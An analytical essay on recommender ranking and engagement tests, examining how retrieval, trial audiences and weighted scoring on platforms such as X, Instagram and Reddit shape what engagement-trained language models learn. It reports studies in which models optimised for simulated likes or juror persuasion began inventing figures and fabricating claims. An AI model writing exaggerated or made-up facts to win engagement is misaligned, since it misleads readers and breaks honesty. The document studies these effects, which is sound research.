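# Recommender ranking and the rewards for engagement-optimised content

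## How engagement tests score posts without a ranker

Social media platforms hold far more posts than anyone could read, so each platform uses a recommender system, or ranker, to pick a small number for each user and put them in order. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines a recommender system as an algorithm that takes a large set of items and determines which of them to display to a user. Its examples include Facebook's news feed and YouTube's homepage.

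Rankers on the large platforms rely heavily on engagement, meaning the likes, replies, shares and viewing time that posts attract. Anyone who posts for money or influence therefore has a reason to write whatever draws engagement, and some of these people now write with language models. A company could also train a language model directly on engagement, reinforcing whatever it did in the posts that drew the most. The worry is that the model might also learn bad habits, such as exaggerating or inventing facts.

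In an engagement test, researchers optimise a model's posts for simulated engagement and then measure the harmful side effects. The optimised agent is the model they train or prompt to write whatever scores best. A second language model, the audience judge, usually reads the posts in place of people. It typically plays an invented person, called a persona, and returns a preference.

Exposure is the number of times a platform shows a post to users, and each showing is called an impression. The response rate is the share of people shown a post who act on it, for example by liking or replying. A test with no ranker shows every post to every judge, so exposure is the same for all posts and the test measures only differences in response.

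### The social media task in *Moloch's Bargain*

The main case is an experiment in *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper that two Stanford researchers, El and Zou, released in October 2025 and presented at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. They trained models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about the news.

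In the social media task, the model writes posts based on news articles. El and Zou drew 1,024 articles from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories for training, and a separate 1,024 for evaluation. They instruct the model to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". The model writes out some reasoning before the post, but the audience sees only the post. For each training article, the model produces two posts in this way.

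An audience of 20 personas, each a short character biography, then judges the posts. The biographies El and Zou print include those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor in the film *Galaxy Quest*. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays all 20. In its prompt, the character is scrolling through a social media feed, sees two posts, and should choose the one they would "like". Each persona returns thoughts about the posts and a choice, and the majority choice wins.

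El and Zou then used the outcome to train the model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they threw away the losing post and trained the model to make the winning one more probable, together with the reasoning that led to it. Writing *a* for the article, *m* for the winning output and π for the probability that the model assigns, the quantity to minimise is

L(RFT) = −E[ log π(*m* | *a*) ]

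where E is the average over all training articles. Their second method, text feedback, keeps this term and adds another. The model must also predict what each persona thought when comparing the two posts, *m*₁ and *m*₂:

L(TFB) = L(RFT) − λ E[ Σᵢ log π(*t*ᵢ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂) ]

Here *t*ᵢ is the written reasoning of persona *i*, the sum runs over all 20 personas, and λ, which El and Zou set to 1, weights the extra term. The idea is that a verdict alone covers the whole post, while the reasoning may identify which part of it appealed. Neither formula has a term for whether the post is true. Rejection fine-tuning also treats a post that wins 11 to 9 the same as one that wins 20 to 0.

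The experiment used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training run took only an hour or two on one graphics processor.

### What the training changed

El and Zou measured success by comparing each trained model head to head with its untrained version on the evaluation articles. The excess win rate is the trained model's share of wins minus 50 percentage points, so zero means no improvement. They measured harm by giving each article and post to GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, with a yes-or-no question (a "probe"), and averaging three runs.

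| Model and training | Excess win rate (points) | Posts with disinformation | Posts with unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +5.44 | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +7.51 | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +2.82 | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | +2.43 | 5.53% | 1.37% |

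Qwen with text feedback won about 57.5 of every 100 comparisons, which El and Zou's abstract reports as a 7.5% engagement boost. This does not mean 7.5% more likes, because each persona gives exactly one like per pair and the total never changes. The abstract also reports 188.6% more disinformation, a rise from roughly 17 posts in 1,024 to roughly 49. That increase is large relative to Qwen's starting rate, but more than 95% of the trained model's posts still passed the disinformation probe.

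Unlike Qwen's, Llama's disinformation rate fell under both methods, while its win rate rose. So winning likes from this audience doesn't always require made-up figures. The untrained Llama model's rate was more than four times that of untrained Qwen, but after text feedback the two were fairly close, at 5.53% and 4.79%. The personas may like a certain density of numbers in a post, with Llama moving down towards it and Qwen moving up, but two models are far too few to establish that.

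The figures for unsafe encouragement (posts that glamorise dangerous or illegal acts) deserve less weight. Qwen's rise under text feedback is about three posts in 1,024, while the three probe runs on the untrained model's posts ranged from 1.37% to 1.95%, a difference of about six posts. Llama's rise is about four posts. Results on harm were also more mixed when El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles.

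The disinformation probe checks only whether the post introduces numbers, statistics or other quantitative claims that the prompt does not explicitly contain. In El and Zou's example, the source article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the model trained with text feedback wrote that the attack killed 80. The probe catches this error, but as worded, it would miss an invented quotation or a false accusation with no figure in it. It would also flag a correct statistic that the model drew from elsewhere.

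El and Zou checked each probe against human annotation of ten positive and ten negative examples. For social media disinformation, the human labels matched the probe's in 18 of 20 cases, for an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad posts that the probe catches, and 1 is perfect.) The probe for unsafe encouragement did worse, with 16 matches and an F1 of 0.75, which El and Zou attribute to how indirect such encouragement can be. Twenty posts per probe is weak support for readings of between 1% and 8%. Ten clean examples are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 3%, a gap about as large as Qwen's whole increase.

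### What the human check covered

Dorothy and her fellow personas are all one OpenAI model, so real people might choose differently. El and Zou tested this only in the sales setting, with Llama trained on text feedback. They recruited 40 people online, dropped two who failed attention checks, and showed each of the rest about 25 pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model. Participants chose which description would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated customers' 55.9%.

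That is decent evidence that the training improved the sales text for actual readers. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, though they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs, so the uncertainty is greater than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies. A bigger limit is that the survey showed each participant both descriptions, so it tested how people responded to the text, not whether they would have come across it in a feed. El and Zou ran no equivalent check on social media posts.

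*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) tests how well persona panels predict engagement with the kind of text that circulates online. It uses headline experiments by the website Upworthy, which recorded real readers' engagement, and compares a panel of ten personas with a plain "generic reader" prompt that gives the same number of scores. The study is based on the premise that a system that ranks text has to predict measured engagement, so resembling a survey sample is not enough. Even a perfect audience judge would only judge posts that somebody had already put in front of it.

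### What the set-up holds constant

Every persona reads both posts, so each post is guaranteed an audience of the same size. Both posts are also about the same article, so the model can't learn that posts about a celebrity divorce do better than posts about a bombing, or that some subjects have small but devoted followings.

The personas cannot scroll past, hide or report a post, so one of the two posts collects a majority of the likes even if both are dreadful. A post that nine personas find revolting still wins if the other eleven mildly prefer it. El and Zou also note that real users, unlike the personas, can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated information, which might reduce the harm.

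Finally, neither post belongs to an account, so there are no followers, past posts or future posts. A content strategy is any repeatable way of writing or posting. Many familiar strategies, such as posting ten times a day, serving a niche, or building trust and then exploiting it, need an account that lasts, so the test cannot reward or punish them. Selection pressure is how strongly a scoring process rewards one content strategy over another, and in this set-up it acts only on wording.

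Keeping the subject and audience fixed makes sense if the aim is to find out whether readers choosing between two versions of a story favour invented numbers. But the result is hard to apply to a platform, where both vary.

In a later paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used a similar setup. They trained small Qwen models to act as the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, arguing before a simulated juror. The reward was how much the juror's belief in a conviction rose over three rounds. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims were easier to identify than in an open-ended social media post. Training raised fabrications per game to more than four times the starting level, and from about one to more than six against a juror who started out sceptical. Wei and colleagues also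 found that false information was among the tactics most strongly associated with a shift in belief, alongside legitimate ones such as logical appeal. This strengthens the case that a reader's reaction can reward fabrication, but the juror, like the personas, has to read every message, with no ranker choosing which ones it sees.

### The four stages of a real feed

A post on a platform goes through several steps before anyone reads it. Published outlines divide these steps slightly differently, but the same four jobs recur. For example, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) puts moderation first, while X, formerly Twitter, filters posts both before and after scoring them.

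1. Candidate retrieval cuts the millions of available posts to the few hundred or thousand that the system will score. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the figure at some 1,700 for X's main feed, a mix of in-network posts (from accounts the user follows) and out-of-network posts (from all other accounts).

2. Scoring estimates how likely this particular user is to take various actions on each candidate. The usual result is a weighted score: the sum of the predicted probabilities, each multiplied by a weight that the platform sets. The code that X (2026) published includes predictions of blocks, mutes and reports, which count against a post.

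3. Integrity filtering removes posts that break the platform's rules. It can also apply a demotion, a rule that lowers a post's score, and so its exposure, without removing it. Because of quality controls like these, "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement", as Thorburn and colleagues put it in a line that Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes.

4. Re-ranking adjusts the order of the list as a whole. If one creator wrote all the top posts, the system may move some of them down, since too little variety can wear users out over the long term.

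El and Zou's test comes closest to a recommender's scoring stage, but it uses one action (the like) instead of many, and a vote of 20 personas instead of a prediction about one user. The second difference matters a good deal because a platform that scores posts separately for each user shows each post to the users it predicts will respond, instead of to everyone alike. This is called matching. Two posts about the Quetta bombing could then go to entirely different people and never compete for the same reader. Some platforms and researchers have also tried scores that reward something besides total approval. A bridging score, for example, favours posts approved by people who usually disagree with each other.

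## Reward as exposure multiplied by response

A post earns a like only if the platform shows it to somebody and that person then likes it. *Social Information Processing in Social News Aggregation*, an early study of the news-sharing site Digg, modelled voting in these two parts. A story's votes depended on its visibility, or how many people could see it, and on its "interestingness", the probability that a person who saw it would vote for it. Research on search engines treats clicks the same way. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) calculates the probability of a click by multiplying the probability that the user examines a result by the probability that the user clicks after examining it. In this model, the probability of examination depends only on the result's rank.

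### Splitting total engagement into its parts

Suppose a platform has N users. Let eᵢᵤ be the number of times it shows post *i* to user *u*, and pᵢᵤ the probability that *u* responds to a showing. The total engagement that the post can expect, Rᵢ, is then

Rᵢ = Σᵤ eᵢᵤ pᵢᵤ = N × [ mean(eᵢ) × mean(pᵢ) + Cov(eᵢ, pᵢ) ]

where the means and the covariance run over all users. The covariance is the mean of the products e × p minus the product of the two means. It is positive when the platform shows the post mainly to people who are likelier than average to respond, and zero when everyone sees the post equally often. The equation is exact and assumes nothing about how the ranker works.

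Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, use a sum of this form to measure a ranking's impact on an item. One of their examples, with two users and two items, illustrates the covariance. One item is relevant to the first user with probability 0.3 and to the second with probability 0.4. A policy meant to share exposure fairly gives this item an exposure of 0 to the first user and 0.7 to the second. Mean relevance and mean exposure are both 0.35, so the first term is 2 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.245. The item's actual impact is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The extra 0.035 is the covariance term, which is positive because all of the item's exposure went to the more interested user.

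On Digg, users differed far more than this. *Social Dynamics of Digg* (2012) fits separate interestingness values for three groups of users. The fit implies medians of about 3% for fans of the person who submitted a story, 10% for fans of other people who voted for it, and 0.2% for everyone else. Digg also had a page that showed users stories submitted or voted for by people they followed. So part of a story's exposure went to people who were at least 16 times as likely as other users to vote for it.

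An engagement test fixes exposure, e. With El and Zou's 20 personas, mean exposure is 1 and the covariance between exposure and response is zero, so the reward R is 20 times the mean response.

Whether R is the right reward depends on what the creator wants. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (2024) sorts earlier models of content creators into exposure games, where creators compete for showings, and engagement games, where they compete for responses. For a creator who earns money per showing, the reward is the sum of e alone. A test that gave all posts equal exposure would then give them equal reward, and the model would have no differences in reward to learn from.

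Engagement tests measure response (p) but not exposure (e), and leaving out response is just as misleading. Automated audits of recommenders, which measured only exposure, found that blindly following recommendations leads to increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. But studies of real users' browsing found that people mostly reach extreme content by other routes. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) explains this difference with a simulation in which different users value items differently. Extreme content is niche, and most of the simulated users rarely pick it when they have a choice, so the recommender can end up showing it less.

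### How selection acts on a trait

So far the unit has been a single post. Engagement tests are about traits, such as exaggeration, that many posts have to different degrees. Evolutionary biologists face a similar problem when they ask how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, and George Price published a general answer in 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as

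w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the amount of the trait in each member of the population, w is the member's fitness, bars mark averages and Δ marks change. Cov(w, z) is the part due to selection, and E(w Δz) is the part due to everything else, such as offspring differing from their parents. Price intended the mathematics for selection in general, not only for genes.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning, in which a language model receives a score for each output and becomes likelier to write the kind that scored well. The population is now everything the model might write. A training step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor ω. Since the probabilities sum to one before and after the step, ω averages to one. If s is the amount of the trait in an output, then

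change in mean(s) = mean(ω × s) − mean(s) = Cov(ω, s)

where all the averages on the right use the old probabilities. Price's second term drops out because an exaggerated post is exaggerated whichever version of the model wrote it.

In a small training step, ω is above or below one roughly in proportion to how far a post's reward is above or below average. So the change in exaggeration is roughly η × Cov(R, s), where η is the size of the step and the covariance is over posts instead of users. Without a ranker, R depends only on mean response, so exaggeration spreads only if exaggerated posts get more likes per showing. With a ranker, R also depends on exposure, so exaggeration can spread because the ranker shows exaggerated posts to more people or to more receptive people, and it can die out even though readers like it.

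Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on four-option arithmetic questions, each with a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer. They rewarded only correct answers in every run. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. When they were right 25% of the time (no better than a guess) or 10% of the time, the hints ended up having almost no effect on its answers. The model learned to defer when deference went together with being right, even though deference itself was never rewarded. A ranker could encourage a trait of writing in the same way, because it changes which traits go together with reward without changing readers' tastes.

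Adding a ranker to an engagement test amounts to editing the reward. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to predict the effects of such edits. The prediction is that each feature of a model's writing will change in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, measured among responses to the same prompt before training. The researchers altered reward models, which score outputs during training, to value headers, lists and similar features more or less, and then ran 54 training runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They set aside two of the eight edits, under which many responses hit the length limit. For the other six, the forecast had the same sign at every starting point in 20 cases, and it gave the right direction in all of them. It also explained 82% of the standardised change in headers, lists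 and length after 200 steps.

An alternative forecast, based on how strongly each reward model rewarded each feature taken separately, explained only 50%. Most of the shortfall was in length, where it explained 7% against the covariance forecast's 84%. Longer responses contained the headers that the edited models rewarded, so they scored higher too, although no one had set a reward for length. If the same holds for platforms, finding out which traits a ranker selects for requires the covariances in actual posts as well as the weights in its published code.

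These forecasts quickly become inaccurate, though. Wang and colleagues also predicted how each of six edits would affect the gap between the reward and the quality as assessed by stronger judges. Between steps 20 and 30, their predicted order had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual order. By step 200 the order had largely reversed (−0.77), although the predicted order held when they used reward models trained on more data.

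Some biologists dismiss the Price equation as a tautology. Frank cites Nowak and Highfield, who argue that it can fool people into believing they have built a model when they have not. Frank accepts that it is an identity but defends it as a way to separate selection from everything else. The critics have a point, because the equation cannot forecast beyond the next step unless somebody supplies the covariance, which shifts as the model changes. Soubki and colleagues also present their version as accounting, not as a way to forecast a training run. But the equation is still useful for identifying what to measure, which is the trait's covariance with total engagement. A test without a ranker measures only the trait's covariance with response.

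### Two posts and a thousand users

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users and two posts about the same event. All users have the same tastes, so matching posts to users has no effect. Of the people who see post A, 10% like it and 1% report it. Of those who see post B, 8% like it and 0.05% report it.

In an engagement test, all 1,000 users see posts A and B, and A gets 100 likes to B's 80. If each user instead has only one slot, a ranker that sorts by the predicted probability of a like gives every slot to A, and B gets no likes.

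Suppose that the ranker also subtracts the predicted probability of a report, multiplied by a weight w. The scores become

A: 0.10 − 0.01w
B: 0.08 − 0.0005w

B overtakes A once 0.0095w exceeds 0.02, which happens at a w of about 2.1. At w = 5, B takes every slot. The platform gives up 20 likes and avoids between nine and ten reports. (The 5 is only for illustration.)

A positive weight on replies can reverse this again. Suppose 3% of the people who see post A reply to it, perhaps to argue, compared with 1% for B. With w still at 5, A ranks above B again once the weight on replies passes 1.375, and at a weight of 2 it takes every slot.

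| How users come to see the posts | Score of A | Score of B | Likes for A | Likes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranker, everyone sees both | – | – | 100 | 80 |
| Ranker counts likes | 0.100 | 0.080 | 100 | 0 |
| Likes, minus 5 × reports | 0.050 | 0.0775 | 0 | 80 |
| Likes, minus 5 × reports, plus 2 × replies | 0.110 | 0.0975 | 100 | 0 |

Readers react to each post the same way in all four rows, but a model trained on likes would learn to write posts like B in the third row and like A in the others.

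### When leaving out the ranker is harmless

One might object that a ranker would add nothing to an audience judge, because platforms train their rankers on likes, replies and viewing time, and both therefore measure audience reaction.

The objection holds if a post's exposure depends only on its mean response and never falls as that response rises. If readers respond more to post A than to post B, A gets at least as much exposure and more response per showing, so its total reward must be higher. A ranker that followed the Probability Ranking Principle would come close to this. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, describe the principle as sorting items by their probability of relevance, from highest to lowest.

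The posts then keep their order, but the strength of selection changes. With equal exposure, A's 10% response rate earns it 1.25 times as much as B's 8%. If exposure is proportional to response, A earns 1.56 times as much, and if each user sees only one post, A earns everything. In Singh and Joachims's example, three male job applicants have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three female applicants have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Under a standard assumption about how attention falls with rank, the men receive on average 71% of the top position's exposure and the women 39%. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure, which is roughly the gap in percentage points. In relative terms, the women receive 45% less exposure than the men, for a difference in average relevance of 0.03. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) likewise warns that ranking may turn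 small differences in content value into large differences in producers' returns.

El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning does not use the margin of victory, so even the strength would not matter, and a ranker this well-behaved would not change the training.

However, the guarantee covers single posts, and a content strategy produces many posts with varying response rates. Suppose a cautious strategy always gets a 9% response, while a sensational one gets 14% half the time and 2% the other half, for an average of 8%. With equal exposure, the cautious strategy gets more responses. If exposure is proportional to response rate, each post's total response is proportional to the square of its response rate, which averages 81 for the cautious strategy and 100 for the sensational one. A ranker that only follows audience response can therefore favour a riskier strategy with a lower average response rate.

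When exposure depends on anything besides the response that counts as reward, the order of single posts can change too, as the penalty on reports showed. Matching can also change it, since a niche post with a low mean response may do well if the ranker finds the few people who want it. El and Zou's results suggest that the choice of audience can matter a lot. Rejection fine-tuning more than doubled Qwen's disinformation rate with the character biographies, but with demographic profiles the rate slipped from 2.70% to 2.38%, a fall of about three posts and so probably no real change. (Text feedback raised the rate with both audiences.)

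The objection also assumes a fixed supply of posts. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) analyses a game in which creators can raise the platform's engagement metric by putting effort into quality or into tricks such as clickbait headlines. Ranking a fixed set of posts by that metric maximises engagement, but once creators adapt to the ranking, the platform can get less engagement than if it had ranked by quality.

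A ranker can learn how people react to a post only after showing it to them. *Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News* (2010) describes how Digg moved a story to the front page once its votes passed a threshold, so the first few voters decided whether most users would see it. Two equally interesting stories could differ widely in popularity because one submitter had more fans.

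Engineers can partly correct for unequal exposure by dividing each click by the probability that the user looked at that position. If users look at the tenth result a tenth as often as the first, a click on the tenth counts ten times as much. The correction fails when the probability is zero, and *Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2020) notes that no algorithm that learns from clicks can be unbiased if users never examine some positions. Similarly, nobody has reacted to a brand-new post yet, so the ranker has to base its first estimate on something else.

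## Candidate retrieval and the first showing of a post

A platform can't run its full scoring model on millions of posts each time someone opens the app, so candidate retrieval first picks a small pool for that user. A post outside the pool can't be shown to that user, however much they would have liked it.

### Posts from followed accounts

X finds in-network posts mostly by looking them up. It keeps recent posts from all its users in memory and, when a user opens the main feed, fetches those by accounts the user follows. According to codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, this store covered the last 48 hours and returned the newest posts first in the code that X released in January 2026. A later version has separate age limits for several sources of posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code, so 48 hours is not a cutoff for the whole feed. X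 also removes posts that the user has already seen, so an author can't earn more by reaching the same fan repeatedly with the same post.

According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, Instagram gathers posts from followed accounts, uses a lightweight model to keep about 700 of them, and calculates a relevance score for about 500.

An account with many followers therefore has an advantage before anyone has read its post. If the account has 50,000 followers, the post can enter up to 50,000 pools by this route, though the real number is lower because only followers who open the app while the post is still fresh count. The advantage is weaker, but still present, on platforms that mostly show videos by strangers. TikTok (2023) states that follower count is not a direct factor in its recommendations, but also that a video is likely to get more views if the account has more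 followers.

### Finding posts by strangers

For out-of-network posts, many platforms use a two-tower model, which consists of two neural networks. One turns a user into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the other does the same for a post. X's user network works from the user's features and past engagement, and its post network works from the post and its author. If x is the user's embedding, y is the post's, and both have d numbers, the similarity between them is their dot product:

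s(x, y) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d

According to *Phoenix*, X's documentation for this model, X normalises the embeddings by scaling each one to length 1. The similarity between a user and a post is then the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. X can calculate the posts' embeddings in advance. When a user opens the app, X only has to calculate that user's embedding and fetch the most similar posts, which a slower model then scores. X released a demonstration in which the model retrieves 200 of about 537,000 sports posts for a user who has engaged with three posts, one each about American football, basketball and ice hockey.

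Training determines where users and posts end up. In a model that three Meta engineers, Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni (2025), in *SocRipple*, describe, each training example is a user u and a video i that the user engaged with. The model assigns that video the probability

P(i | u) = exp(s(u, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(u, j))

where j runs over all the videos in the same training batch, including i. Raising this probability pulls the user's embedding towards videos the user liked and pushes it away from the others. Two videos therefore end up close together when the same people engage with them, even if they look quite different.

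Retrieval by embedding similarity favours posts with a recognisable topic. Suppose each number in an embedding stood for one topic, although real embeddings are rarely so tidy. A post purely about football would be (1, 0, 0, 0), and a post that mixed four topics equally would be (½, ½, ½, ½). For a user who engages only with football, the similarity is 1 for the first post and 0.5 for the second. If there are thousands of pure football posts, the mixed post never enters that user's candidate pool. A panel of 20 personas might well prefer the mixed post, because it has a little for everyone and the panel sees it without a retrieval step.

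X's post network also takes the author as an input, so an account that has long attracted football fans can probably reach them more easily with its next post. Facebook's short-video feed also relies on similarity. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, it gathers videos similar to those the user recently interacted with, and videos from accounts similar to those the user follows, then keeps roughly 10 to 100.

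### The trial audience

These methods work less well for a new post, because nobody has reacted to it yet. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. A common solution is to show the post to a small trial audience, then to more people if they respond well. Tech Brew (2020) reported that TikTok was already doing this.

Instagram used to rank recommended reels, its short videos, mainly by how an account's followers engaged with them. As a result, the accounts with the largest followings often got the most reach, according to Instagram's *Helping Creators Find New Audiences*. The company announced a new system in April 2024, and its *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) describes the finished version. Instagram now shows each reel to followers and to a small group of non-followers it expects to enjoy it. The reels that perform best are shown to a slightly wider audience, the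 best of those to a wider one still, and so on. In a later podcast interview, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, compared the process to an audition but called this a simplification, according to Pitchonnet's *How Instagram ranks posts*.

X sets aside less room for little-seen posts from small accounts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, its ranker can lift one post towards slot 15 or 16 of a 35-post feed if the post has fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers.

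Choosing a new video's first viewers well makes a large difference. SocRipple, a system built by Jaspal and colleagues, shows a new video to the creator's followers, then to users whose embeddings are close to those of the early engagers. The first people to engage therefore help determine who sees the video next. In an offline test on videos less than a day old, when the system used followers alone, the 200 videos it retrieved for each user included 4.8% of those that users engaged with. Adding similar users raised this to 13.2%. In a two-week live test, SocRipple increased new videos' share of distribution by 36%, while the engagement rate on them stayed level with the control group's.

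### How much of the result is luck

Posts A and B from the earlier example, with response rates of 10% and 8%, show how unreliable a small trial can be. Suppose the platform promotes a post if at least 9% of its trial viewers like it.

| Trial viewers | Likes needed | Chance that A passes | Chance that B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 68% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 87% | 13% |

With 100 viewers, the better post (A) fails about one time in three, and the worse post (B) passes two times in five. A therefore passes about 1.7 times as often as B with 100 viewers, and more than six times as often with 1,000. Over many posts A's strategy still does better, so the noise weakens selection pressure without reversing it.

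More viewers don't help if they are the wrong ones. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, describe how they dealt with this on a large short-video service at Google. They estimate the share of a video's viewers who are satisfied as

μ = (α + N₊) / (α + β + N)

where N is the number of impressions, N₊ is the number that satisfied the viewer, and α and β encode a starting guess. If both start at 1, a video with 10 satisfied viewers out of 100 gets an estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. That is more than the whole gap between posts A and B.

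The engineers then withheld a new video from any user whose predicted satisfaction was more than two standard deviations below μ, because that user was probably a poor match. In a live test, this cut trial impressions by 20%, yet the number of videos available for recommendation grew by 10%. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026) tested a method for cleaning up early feedback. In a five-day test on a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users, the method improved both viewing and actions such as likes.

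A large increase in cheap AI-made content could make trials less reliable. In *After One-Click Video*, Zou and Xu (2026) reason that because users' attention is limited, a platform that receives ten times as many new videos must either give each one a tenth as many trial viewers or use ten times as much of its users' time on untested videos. Their toy model has three rounds of trials, with 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers, and 5% of new videos are good at the start. If only the supply of mediocre videos grows, almost all videos in the top pool are still good when the total volume triples, but only about 12% are good when it rises tenfold.

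Zou and Xu picked these numbers for illustration. When they halved or doubled one setting at a time, good videos fell below half of the top pool at anywhere from about three to about forty times the original volume. The model also leaves out any screening before the trial, so the direction of the result is more believable than the multiples.

### Recency and Reddit's hot score

Platforms differ in how quickly a post loses its chance of reaching viewers. On YouTube, many videos get most of their views a month or more after upload, according to OutlierKit's *How the YouTube Algorithm Works, Explained by YouTube's Head of Discovery*, so a slow first hour doesn't mean a video has failed. YouTube has found no evidence that publishing time affects long-term viewership, though it says publishing when the audience is active may bring more immediate views.

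Reddit, where users vote posts up or down, once published a formula that makes the trade between popularity and age explicit. A copy of this "hot" score, which alfg (2012), in *Reddit ranking algorithm*, posted online, is

hot = log₁₀(max(|v|, 1)) + sign(v) × t / 45,000

Here v is net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and t is the number of seconds from a fixed moment in December 2005 to the post's submission. The sign is 1 if v is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero.

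For a post with positive net votes, multiplying the votes by ten adds exactly 1 to the score, because log₁₀(10v) = log₁₀(v) + 1. Submitting the post 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later also adds exactly 1. So a post with 100 net votes ties with one submitted 12.5 hours later that has 10. Matching a post that is 25 hours newer takes a hundred times as many net votes.

Early votes matter most, since going from 1 net vote to 10 raises the score as much as going from 10 to 100. A single downvote could also remove a new post from contention. By April 2012, the time term for a new post had reached about 4,470, so a new post with one net vote scored about 4,470 and one with zero net votes scored 0. A variant of the code on a Blender project site applies the sign of the net vote count to the logarithm instead of the time term, so a single downvote does not cancel the time term. It then adjusts the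 scores of posts with more than one downvote separately, to make negative votes count for more on controversial posts.

### Strategies that pay at this stage

Each new follower puts an account's later posts into one more candidate pool, so a creator can benefit from a post that earns few likes but many follows. El and Zou's models could not learn this, because their posts were not tied to accounts. Keeping to one subject also helps, because the retrieval model learns which users respond to the account. A post by an unknown author has neither advantage, even if it has broad appeal.

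Timeliness matters most where posts expire quickly. Under Reddit's formula, an accurate account of a bombing posted 25 hours after a sloppy one can overtake it with a hundredth of the votes, but most interested readers may have moved on by then. Creators therefore have a reason to publish before checking the facts. Reusing an old successful post is harder, because X removes posts that are too old or that the user has already seen.

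Small trials also reward posting more. If each trial is independent and has 100 viewers, the chance that at least one of three posts like B passes is 79%, compared with 68% for a single post like A. With 1,000 viewers, the chances are 35% for the three posts and 87% for the single post. A language model can write three posts almost as easily as one, so posting more is an obvious strategy for an optimised agent.

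Instagram's *Trial reels* describes how creators can test videos on non-followers before sharing them with everyone. Social Media Today gives the limit as 20 a day. Todd Sherman of YouTube has said that its short-video algorithm does not favour creators for posting more often and that many low-quality clips can count against a creator, according to ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm*.

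Trial showings of a post measure quick reactions, which may favour exaggeration. codepointer argues, from reading X's code and not from data on actual posts, that early likes can spread a post to millions of people before blocks and reports build up. If this is right, exaggeration works best when the ranker promotes a post before readers see through it.

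## Predicted actions and the weights placed on them

The ranker orders the posts that candidate retrieval has selected. X's published code gives an unusually detailed view of how a large platform does this. The company, then called Twitter, released part of its ranking code in 2023 and replaced it with code for a new system on 20 January 2026. Updates followed on 15 May and 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

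### What the model reads and predicts

The new scoring model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and was adapted from the language model Grok. It takes in the candidate posts and a record of what the user has liked, replied to, shared and so on. X says the system has no hand-engineered features, so the model has to learn from users' behaviour what makes a post relevant to someone.

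For each post, the model estimates how likely the user is to take various actions. X's description lists 15. Eleven count in a post's favour: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, visiting the author's profile, watching a video, expanding a photo, sharing, lingering on the post and following the author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. codepointer found 18 probabilities and an estimate of viewing time in the January code, which splits sharing into three kinds and adds clicks on quoted posts. By August the model made about sixty predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

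For user *u* and post *i*, the weighted score is then

S(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ P(a | u, i)

where *a* runs over the actions and wₐ is the weight on each. Several adjustments follow. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the ranker squeezes the score into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a non-negative sum. It multiplies the scores of out-of-network posts by 0.75, so a stranger's post needs a score a third higher to draw level with a followed account's original post. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author.

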